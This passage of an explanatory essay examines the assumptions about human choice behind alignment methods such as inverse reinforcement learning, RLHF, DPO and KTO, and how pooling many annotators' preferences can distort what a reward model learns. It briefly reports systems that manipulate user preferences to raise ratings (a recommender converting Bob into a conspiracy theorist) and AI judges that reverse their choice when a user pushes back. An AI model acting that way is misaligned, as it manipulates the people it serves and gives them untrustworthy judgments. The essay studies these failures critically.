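People mostly treated cycles and the effects of extra options as mistakes. The results for independence are harder to interpret. The rate of revision was low, but it was even lower for choices that gave people worse chances of better prizes, which hardly anyone would defend, so the low rate may not mean that people intended to violate independence. Independence and the rule against those worse choices both involve mixtures of lotteries, and Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people may not have understood why their choices broke these rules.

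In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices in 31 percent of conflicts with the independence axiom and in 31 percent of conflicts with its opposite, which doesn't strengthen the case for independence. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the axiom about twice as often as they dropped it. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

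Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the revised choices are closer to what people want, because people made them with more information. That assumption is reasonable, but someone might instead change a considered choice because a tidy rule made her doubt it, and her recorded choices would look the same in either case.

### Values and decision procedures

Any system that tries to infer what people want by watching them, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning, faces the same problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function, which contains her values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behavior the two produce together.

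Suppose Nora always picks A over B and B over C. Two very different accounts fit.

| Account | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer | 2 | 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Perfect minimizer | −2 | −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward |

Both accounts predict the same choice from every menu, but they imply different ways of helping her. A system that uses the first account will find her flat A, while one that uses the second, in which she keeps choosing the worst flat by mistake, will find her flat C.

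Noisy choices don't help us tell the two accounts apart either. Suppose the log-odds of Nora choosing A over B are k times A's reward minus B's. With the first set of rewards and k = 1, the log-odds are 1 × (2 − 1) = 1. With the second set and k = −1, they are −1 × (−2 + 1) = 1. Nora picks A about 73 percent of the time in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. More observation can't help, because they assume that the system inferring the reward function already predicts the person perfectly in every situation. This ambiguity is worse than not knowing the zero point of a scale, since opposite actions can be best under different reward functions that fit the same behavior. Whatever the system does, it can't rule out a reward function under which it loses at least half as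 much as the worst possible behavior could.

When two explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Turning a maximizer into a minimizer and reversing the rewards adds only a few symbols to the program, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

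Some of the simplest accounts of Nora's behavior are absurd. In one, her only goal is to do what she does, so she never makes a mistake. In another, she has no values and acts from fixed habits. A program needs very little beyond a description of her behavior to generate either account. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce that behavior, so none can be much shorter than these.

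A sensible account would probably be longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number raises her offer for chocolates compared with wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Which account is shortest also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right account is the shortest, but only by already knowing which account is right.

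### Assumptions that restore an answer

People routinely recognize one another's mistakes and often agree about them. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about values and rationality that they didn't learn from behavior alone. They call these normative assumptions. Any system that infers values needs some of them.

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious approach in which one option counts as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Nora picks A over B in the morning and B over A in the evening, but picks either over D at any time. Then A and B both count as better for her than D, but the method doesn't rank A against B. Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose what is good for them unless there is evidence otherwise, which rules out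 the perfect minimizer.

The method can leave many pairs unranked, so Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices made under conditions that impair judgment. If the evening listings give the wrong commute for A, the analyst can ignore the evening choices and rank A above B. This works well when someone has plainly misunderstood an option, but it is harder when she understood both and the analyst merely thinks she chose badly.

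Suppose Nora stays with an electricity supplier that costs her €300 a year more than another. She may be making a mistake, or avoiding the effort of switching may be worth €300 to her. *Rationalizations and mistakes* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) examines how the best policy depends on which is true. If she is making a mistake, moving her to the cheaper supplier is worth €300 a year to her. If she is avoiding effort that matters that much to her, pushing her to make the switch herself gains her nothing.

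A system can also model particular biases and infer them together with values, as Owain Evans and colleagues did in 2015 for impatience and false beliefs. In one of their examples, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Their model can treat the doughnut as a temptation and infer that she would rather have eaten at the café. But it can infer this only because the researchers have already decided that her earlier plan is better evidence of her values than her choice at the shop door.

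In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them. Their method required either knowing the person's reward function on some tasks or assuming that the person was close to rational. In simulations, learning a model of the person's planning could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the learned model was only approximate, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

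None of this helps if the data already make a value look like an error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational person can look error-prone when forced to choose between options they can't compare. A standard model treats the variation in such choices as noise around a ranking the person doesn't have.

### When the assumptions are wrong

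Some wrong assumptions are harmless. If a system assumes Nora's choices are twice as noisy as they are, it doubles all her scores but still ranks the flats correctly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how far people can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward function leads to the wrong actions. The usual model of noisy choice still identifies the best actions as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation, but systematic mistakes break that condition.

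A wrong assumption about patience can do more damage. Suppose one flat is free in a month and worth 2 to Nora, and another is free in two months and worth 3. She is impatient, and each month of waiting halves a flat's value to her. The first flat is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 today, and the second 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. She chooses the first flat over her current home 73 percent of the time, and the second 68 percent.

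Now suppose the system assumes that each month of waiting reduces a flat's value by only 10 percent. From the same choices, it infers that the first flat is worth 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 and the second 0.75 / 0.81 = 0.93. If both flats become free today, it will choose the first for her, although she would prefer the second. More observations of the same kind would only raise the probability it assigns to the wrong ranking.

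In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong model of how people choose, such as one with a slightly wrong discount rate, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function. Their results don't show how large the errors usually are. But a good fit to a person's choices can't rule out large errors, because a wrong model of how she decides may fit just as well as the right one.

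## Which alignment methods assume more than human data support?

Every method that trains an AI system on human choices relies on a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the system can learn the wrong objective even from an accurate record of what people did. The main methods rely on different models, but most share the assumptions that have the least evidence.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

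Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats a person as noisily rational. The chance that Nora takes action a is

P(a) = e^(k × R(a)) / (the sum of e^(k × R) over all the actions available)

where R(a) is the reward that the action leads to, and k measures how reliably she picks the better action. This is Luce's model applied to actions. It assumes that Nora can compare every action with every other, that her comparisons contain no cycles, and that R and k stay the same while the system watches her. It doesn't assume that people share a reward function, because the system can fit one to each person.

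Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) does more harm here than in methods based on pairs, because people usually choose among many actions at once. Suppose Nora spends half her Saturdays in a café and half in a park. One path leads to the café, and three nearly identical paths lead to the park. If the system treats each path as a separate action, equal rewards would imply that she goes to the park three times out of four. To explain the even split with k = 1, it has to infer that the café is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more to her than the park, although she likes them equally. Grouping the paths by destination removes the error, but deciding which paths belong together requires knowing what Nora cares about.

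### RLHF

With only two options, Luce's formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to this model. Each response has a fixed utility. An annotator adds a personal bias to each response and always picks the one with the higher total. Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Under these assumptions, each annotator would answer the same question the same way every time. The formula also follows if each annotator's judgment fluctuates, so a good fit doesn't show which explanation is true.

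A reward model needs one more assumption than a leaderboard. Chatbot Arena has thousands of votes on each chatbot, but each response in RLHF data typically appears in a single comparison. That is too little data to estimate each response's score separately, so the reward model has to compute the score from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that its score differences approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true utility varies smoothly with those features. Smoothness is hard to guarantee because a small change in the text can greatly change its utility, as when adding or removing "not" makes advice about combining two drugs unsafe.

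Developers then train the language model to get a high reward, with a penalty for straying from the model they started with. Because the reward is weighed against this penalty, the size of each score gap matters as well as its sign.

### How DPO follows from RLHF

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that algebra can remove the separate reward model. For a given prompt, let r(y) be the reward of response y, π₀(y) the starting model's probability of producing it, and π(y) the trained model's probability. RLHF maximizes the average, over responses that the trained model produces, of

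r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a new model,

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Putting this into the RLHF objective leaves β log Z − β log(π(y) / π\*(y)). The average of the last logarithm is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are the same. So π\* is the best model RLHF could produce.

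For two responses to the same prompt, β log Z is identical and cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π\*(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π\*(B) / π₀(B))

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this difference into the probability that people choose A. DPO adjusts the language model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. DPO therefore makes the same assumptions about people as RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

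Suppose the starting model answers a question with A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent of the time, and people choose A over B 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by e², or 7.39, so the trained model gives A about 65 percent of the time. If β is 1, it gives A only 40 percent of the time, so it still usually gives the answer most people reject.

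When a pair of responses has only one vote, the recorded choice is unanimous, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes an alternative, identity preference optimization, which aims for a fixed gap. This limits overfitting, but the size of the gap isn't based on anything people have said about how much better one response is.

### KTO

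*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from prospect theory. Its method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, learns from single responses that people have labeled good or bad. In the formula that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, an outcome z above the reference point z₀ has a value of (z − z₀)^0.88, and one below it has a value of −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88. Both 0.88 and 2.25 are medians across people. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, because it makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

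KTO replaces these powers with the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, because the powers make training unstable. The reward of a response is the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is than the starting model to produce it. The reference point is the trained model's average reward. If σ stands for the S-shaped curve, the value of a response is

- λ × σ(β × (reward − reference point)) if its label is good
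- λ × σ(β × (reference point − reward)) if its label is bad

and training raises the average value. The weight λ can differ between good and bad responses.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses less of prospect theory than its name suggests. It leaves out distorted probabilities because annotators don't see how likely the model was to give each response. It also has no loss aversion by default, because the weight λ is 1 for both good and bad responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving good responses somewhat more total weight than bad ones generally worked best, which is the opposite of loss aversion.

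The reference point and the curve both affect performance. In one experiment, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5 percent on a test of school mathematics, compared with 40 percent for DPO. Removing the reference point lowered KTO's score to 49.5 percent, and replacing the curve with a straight line lowered it to 42 percent. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' comparisons, KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But a higher mathematics score doesn't show that KTO describes people better. Most of KTO's labels also came from ordinary comparisons, with the preferred response marked good and the rejected one bad.

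The curve may produce part of the gain by limiting the effect of wrong labels. DPO gives the most weight to comparisons that contradict its current scores. When the scores favor the rejected response by 5 points, the weight is 0.99 out of a possible 1. KTO gives a weight of 0.007, out of a possible 0.25, to a response labeled good that falls 5 points below the reference point on the same scale. This low weight protects KTO from mislabeled examples, but Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that it can also make KTO ignore correct labels that are hard to learn.

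KTO fits one score to each response, so it couldn't represent cyclic preferences even if people had them. Its data can't reveal such cycles either, because annotators never compare two responses. KTO also assumes that "good" means the same thing to every annotator. A strict annotator and a lenient one might rank ten answers identically but label half of them differently.

### Comparisons without scores

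Other methods estimate the probability that people prefer A to B separately for each pair, without assuming that it comes from a difference in scores. In Nash learning, the version Raheja and Pochhi describe, the goal of training is a model whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other model. Such a method can handle Nora's cycle among three flats.

These methods still need people to choose one response from each pair, and they assume that people will keep choosing at the same rates. They also treat how often people choose a response as a measure of how important the choice is. As a result, they can give correcting a spelling mistake as much weight as removing dangerous advice, as Bradley–Terry scores can.

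### The assumptions compared

In the table, "yes" means that the method needs the assumption. The last column rates the assumption as a general claim about people.

| Assumption | Inverse reinforcement learning | RLHF and DPO | KTO | Pairs without scores | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Mainly with three or more options | No | No | Contradicted |
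| Score gaps show how much a difference matters | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but choice rates take their place | Doubtful |
| Preferences stay the same across times and wordings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contradicted |
| One function fits everyone | No | Usually | Usually | Usually, for choice rates | Contradicted |
| People usually recognize a clearly better option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supported |

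Transitivity is rated doubtful rather than contradicted because most people's choices at any given moment are compatible with a ranking, and cyclic preferences explain little of the variation in Chatbot Arena votes. Completeness is also rated doubtful because few experiments let people decline to choose. The rating for a shared utility function reflects disagreement between people, and pooling their answers creates problems even when each person is consistent.

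Some of these failures do little harm. For example, comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the scores' zero point, but Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the best model unchanged. Forcing a choice between two answers that nobody can rank is also fairly harmless if both are acceptable. It matters more when the answers express different values, because the wording of the question may determine which one the system learns to give.

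### Near-duplicate answers

Whether IIA causes errors depends on how many answers annotators see at once. Xu and colleagues use an example with three guesses at a person's favorite pet: "cat", "feline" and "dog". If 60 percent of people prefer cats and 40 percent prefer dogs, 60 percent choose "cat" when shown only "cat" and "dog", and the reward model correctly gives it the higher score. When all three guesses are shown, the cat lovers divide evenly between "cat" and "feline", so each gets 30 percent and "dog" gets 40 percent. The reward model then scores "dog" ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than either of the others. A model trained to maximize this score would guess "dog", even though most people prefer cats.

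Xu and colleagues produced the same reversal with a real reward model. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. About 70 percent of the simulated choices favored GPT-4's answers. When each training example contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70 percent of new cases. When each example contained three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell below 50 percent. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, but the arithmetic behind the reversal doesn't depend on the number of prompts or on whether the annotators are human.

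In Xu and colleagues' analysis, RLHF and DPO fail in this way only with three or more answers per question. Near-copies also distorted pairwise comparisons in the Arena votes, but only slightly. A developer who switches from pairs to longer lists without changing the formula therefore makes the error much worse.

Some other training methods fail even with pairs because they use the logarithm of a response's probability as its score. Suppose there are 10 ways to phrase a short answer that 60 percent of people prefer, and 100 ways to phrase a long answer that the rest prefer. Fitting the 60–40 split makes each short phrasing 1.5 times as likely as each long one. But there are ten times as many long phrasings, so the model gives the short answer only 13 percent of the time.

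### Preferences that the system can change

All these methods treat the person's preferences as fixed, which is especially risky when the system itself can influence them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he would hate this, and he rates it at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories add up to

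−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

A system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, even though he didn't want that. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have this kind of objective.

Using only Bob's original preferences avoids this incentive, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns them, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They argue that a reward model fitted once and then maximized can cause it too, for example when a therapy chatbot learns from a client who still endorses unhealthy habits of thought.

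The numbers don't show which version of Bob should decide. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers come with a different story. For example, the system might be introducing Bob to music he would come to love. They compared eight ways of defining the right objective when preferences change. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing.

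The damage grows with the system's opportunities to change people. A reward model that chooses between two summaries of a news article has few such opportunities, while a companion chatbot that talks to someone every day for a year has many. If the user rates the chatbot higher at the end of the year, it may have served the user well, or it may have changed what the user wants.

### How stable are annotators' judgments?

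Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if someone reversed their choices. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a justification. Four times per worker, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. The workers failed to report 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One worker chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response for calling Lucifer "the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun".

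Psychologists call this choice blindness. The result is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than it seems, because the workers had made their choices before the swap, and Wu didn't ask them to judge the same pair again. In about a third of the swapped cases, the written reasons fitted the original choice rather than the response on the screen. The page also showed only one response, so workers had nothing to compare it with. The study does show that a written justification is a poor check on whether a label records what the annotator chose. The workers also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, though the two responses in many of these pairs may have been about equally good.

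Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the same dataset with some of the labels reversed. Reversing about 16 percent of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap, while halving the larger model's took about 33 percent. Accuracy fell more slowly. With 30 percent of labels reversed, the smaller model lost 4.5 percentage points. This was roughly a quarter of its original advantage over chance, which was only about 17 points, though Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged.

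A smaller score gap can be harmless, because random labeling errors shrink the gap between responses but, with enough data, don't change their order. If 90 percent of people prefer one response, reversing 30 percent of the labels at random lowers its recorded share to 66 percent. If 60 percent prefer it, the share falls to 54 percent. Errors concentrated in particular kinds of comparison are more dangerous. When Wu reversed the 30 percent of labels where the score gap was smallest, the smaller model's ranking changed on about 40 percent of test pairs, compared with 20 percent when the same number of labels were reversed at random. People are also likely to make the most mistakes on these close comparisons.

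Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, a procedure called best-of-N selection. When half the training labels were reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, which is unavoidable because such labels carry no information. But the scores from the model that picked them still rose as the number of responses increased, so a rising score is no evidence of improvement. Quality was measured with the reward model trained on the original labels, not by asking people.

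Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two existing sets of ratings. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two similar requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Among pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in about 17 percent of cases and by at most 15 points in 71 percent.

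Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not just random noise around a shared opinion.

That doesn't make the consistent annotators right. Someone who rates every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent and also raises the average, so part of the difference could come from how people use the scale. The test of wording was also small, with seven pairs of prompts and 100 annotators, and the annotators rated single items, which may be less stable than choosing between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. They think people probably judge clear differences in quality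 reliably, and they are mainly concerned about questions of values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

### Bradley–Terry as a ranking device

A reward model may be useful even if its assumptions about human choice are false. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex process. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any scores that do so select the same best response. To show that the Bradley–Terry formula isn't essential, they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison and using its output as the score.

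Their argument replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with a weaker assumption, that people become more likely to choose the better response as the difference in utility grows. This allows for many kinds of noise, but it still requires a true utility function and people who choose the better response at least half the time. It doesn't cover cyclic preferences, or subtle errors that mislead most annotators. Their proof that a model that agrees with annotators also ranks responses correctly requires the model to match more than 85 percent of the labels. Wu's reward model, trained on the original labels, matched about two thirds.

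The order of the rewards is also enough only for some uses. Best-of-N selection depends only on the order, but RLHF and DPO weigh the reward against a penalty for straying from the starting model, so the size of the gap between rewards matters too. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, a gap of 1 led the trained model to give answer A 65 percent of the time. A gap of 2 would preserve the order but raise that to 93 percent. The sizes matter even more when training has to sacrifice quality on one kind of question to improve another. The defense of Bradley–Terry therefore works better for picking one answer from a list than for training a model.

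### Better labels and other sources of reward

Another defense is that the data, rather than the formula, are at fault. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million after checks by people and AI models. Reward models trained on these with the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to the small starting set did not improve results.

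Careful checking by people helped the most. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, while those who also had written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. Reversing discarded labels that appeared wrong and adding them back to the data raised the best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6.

This is good evidence that many inconsistent labels are mistakes that a more careful annotator would correct, but weaker evidence that human preferences fit a single function. Liu and colleagues kept many comparisons because they agreed with existing reward models, which already assign one score to each response. Such a filter can remove minority tastes and real cyclic preferences along with the mistakes, and the remaining data will then fit the Bradley–Terry model better than people's actual preferences do.

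Developers also use sources of reward that need fewer human comparisons. An AI model can judge which response better follows written principles or rubrics, as in constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. This makes the standard explicit, but developers who then fit a reward model to the AI's comparisons still assume that one score per response can express them. AI judges can also be unstable. In Wu's study, when a user disagreed with an AI judge's choice and asked it to reconsider, the typical judge changed its choice about 91 percent of the time. This matters less when the judge compares responses without anyone challenging its choices.

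Verifiable rewards avoid human comparisons by checking a mathematical answer against the known solution or running a program through tests. These tasks require no model of human choice, although someone still has to decide what the tests cover. Liu and colleagues argue that simple rules can't capture more complex preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues say human judgments remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. As automatic checks replace human comparisons on questions with clear answers, the comparisons left to people will increasingly concern tone, harm and contested advice, where their judgments are least stable.

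## What is lost when many people share one utility function?

AI developers usually fit one reward model to comparisons from many people. Even if each person's choices fit a utility function perfectly, the pooled comparisons may not fit any single function. A shared function that does fit can still serve people badly, because the comparisons don't show how strongly each person prefers one option to another.

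### Cycles from consistent people

Suppose three annotators rank three answers to the same question.

| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Short | Detailed | Friendly |
| Omar | Detailed | Friendly | Short |
| Petra | Friendly | Short | Detailed |

Among three annotators, the short answer beats the detailed one, the detailed answer beats the friendly one, and the friendly answer beats the short one, each by two votes to one. Nicolas de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. The numbers are the same as in the example of the advisor with three meeting places, except that they come from different people rather than different days. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, although every annotator has a clear favorite.

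The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that cycles would be probable in large groups if every combination of rankings were equally likely, but even small systematic departures can make them much rarer. In 1948, Duncan Black proved that majorities can't form a cycle if the options can be lined up so that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favorite. Answers might line up this way if they differ only in length, but might not if they also differ in tone and political slant. The votes between chatbots had only a small cyclic component, so cycles are probably a minor part of what pooling loses.

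### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could combine people's rankings of three or more options into a shared one. He set five conditions:

- The method works for every combination of complete and transitive rankings.
- The shared ranking is complete and transitive.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the shared ranking puts A above B.
- The shared ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B. Arrow called this independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is a different condition from Luce's.
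- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five. Majority voting, for example, fails the second.

Arrow's theorem assumes that the method uses only people's rankings of the options. Arrow thought that comparing one person's utility with another's was meaningless. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal utilities don't remove the impossibility if they can't be compared between people, but that some kinds of comparison do. If we can say that Nora gains twice as much from a change as Omar loses, we can add up gains and losses. If we can say which of them is worse off, we can rank options by how the worst-off person fares. Both methods meet the other conditions.

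### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by considering lotteries. Greaves sets out Harsanyi's three assumptions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. First, each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility. Second, the shared ranking satisfies them too. Third, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Given these assumptions, the shared ranking must order lotteries by the sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, on suitably chosen scales.

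The theorem doesn't show how to choose each person's scale. Suppose Nora gives answer A a utility of 1 and answer B a utility of 0, while Omar does the reverse. Each answer then totals 1. If we multiply Omar's utilities by 3, they describe his choices between gambles just as well, but B now wins by 3 to 1. Choosing his scale therefore requires a comparison between Omar and Nora that neither person's choices provide.

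Harsanyi took his theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of well-being. The risk-averse man gave flat B a utility of 0.8 although it benefited him only half as much as A, so the sum would overstate B's benefit to him. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, summarizes the objection as a mismatch between an ordinal theory and a conclusion that requires cardinal utility.

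Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" had no meaning precise enough to pick out one scale, so Harsanyi was free to choose one. On her view, the dispute is about words. Her argument may justify Harsanyi's use of the term, but the choice of scale still matters because it can change which answer has the highest total.

### How a reward model counts votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Who the person is can be hidden context, for example. They prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, the points system that favored the direct strategy over the careful one. Here, that means ranking answers by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited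 data, a separate score for each answer, and that every pair is compared equally often.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best fit scores answers in the same order as their average actual win rates. In the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

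Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40 percent prefer B to A. The result then depends on where that 40 percent rank C.

| Ranking of the other 40 percent | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C | 80% | 70% | A |
| B, C, A | 60% | 70% | B |

Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so the Borda count breaks Arrow's fourth condition. It also gives people a reason to lie. If the 40 percent really hold the first ranking, they can get B by pretending to hold the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive. Paid annotators may have little interest in lying, but an organized group of customers might have more.

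The Borda count also has the advantage of favoring broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, as Halpern and colleagues explain. With the second ranking, B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 percent put A last. Critics say the rule also favors bland answers.

A reward model that computes scores from features of the text can do worse than the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Ge and colleagues that such a model can score an answer above one that every annotator prefers. For example, if length were the model's only feature and people usually preferred longer answers, the model would score the longer answer higher even where everyone preferred the shorter one.

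### When a mild preference outvotes a strong need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The developer trains the chatbot on users' comparisons of its answers, so it mentions the grant less. This change helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

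These numbers fit the story, assuming that we can compare the two groups' utilities:

| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Grant information | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |

If all the students choose the answer they prefer, the essay tips win 80 percent of the comparisons, and the reward model scores them higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. The grant information has the higher average utility, but the votes would be the same even if it were worth only 0.01 to the low-income students.

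Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single one. An answer that some people love and others dislike should get a wide distribution. They tested the method on a dataset in which some annotators had judged answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The model detected where the two standards conflicted, even though it was not told which one applied. Penalizing answers with widely spread scores also made the model much less likely to prefer responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

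A distribution of utilities for each answer can show a developer that people disagree, but not who needs which answer. Comparisons also don't always determine how wide the distribution should be. If every pair of answers splits the votes evenly, the answers could all have the same narrow distribution or the same wide one, because two random draws from the same distribution are equally likely to come out higher.

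### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the same worst-case ratio that Zhao and colleagues use, but they average over people instead of queries. They assume that every answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal β times the difference in their utilities. This β measures how reliably people choose the better answer and is unrelated to the β in DPO. At β = 5, a person chooses an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 about 99.3 percent of the time.

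Noise can help because people with a mild preference answer almost at random, while people with a strong need nearly always choose the same way. In the Pell Grant example, the essay tips win 79 percent of comparisons at β = 100 but 45 percent at β = 5.

Noise doesn't solve the problem completely, because a person can't give an answer more than 100 percent of their votes, however strongly they need it. Suppose β is 10 and there are many possible answers. A minority of 4.8 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The majority value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but it moves their votes only 20 times as far from an even split. Since the minority is about a twentieth of the majority's size, the two groups' votes cancel and every comparison splits evenly.

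The special answer has an average utility of 0.048, and each of the others about 0.0095. No method can tell from the votes which answer is special, so it will probably choose one that is only a fifth as good. In general, when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 10. For large β, it is almost exactly β / 2.

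Gölz and colleagues then compare training methods, assuming unlimited comparisons. Nash learning, which works from pairs without scores, achieves the best possible guarantee.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on leaving the starting model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β / 2 | About β / 2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most about β² / 4 | Can grow exponentially with β, or have no upper bound |

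An example adapted from their proof, again with β = 10, shows how RLHF can do so much worse when training can move only a limited distance from the starting model.

| Answer | Nearly everyone | 3 people in 10,000 | Average |
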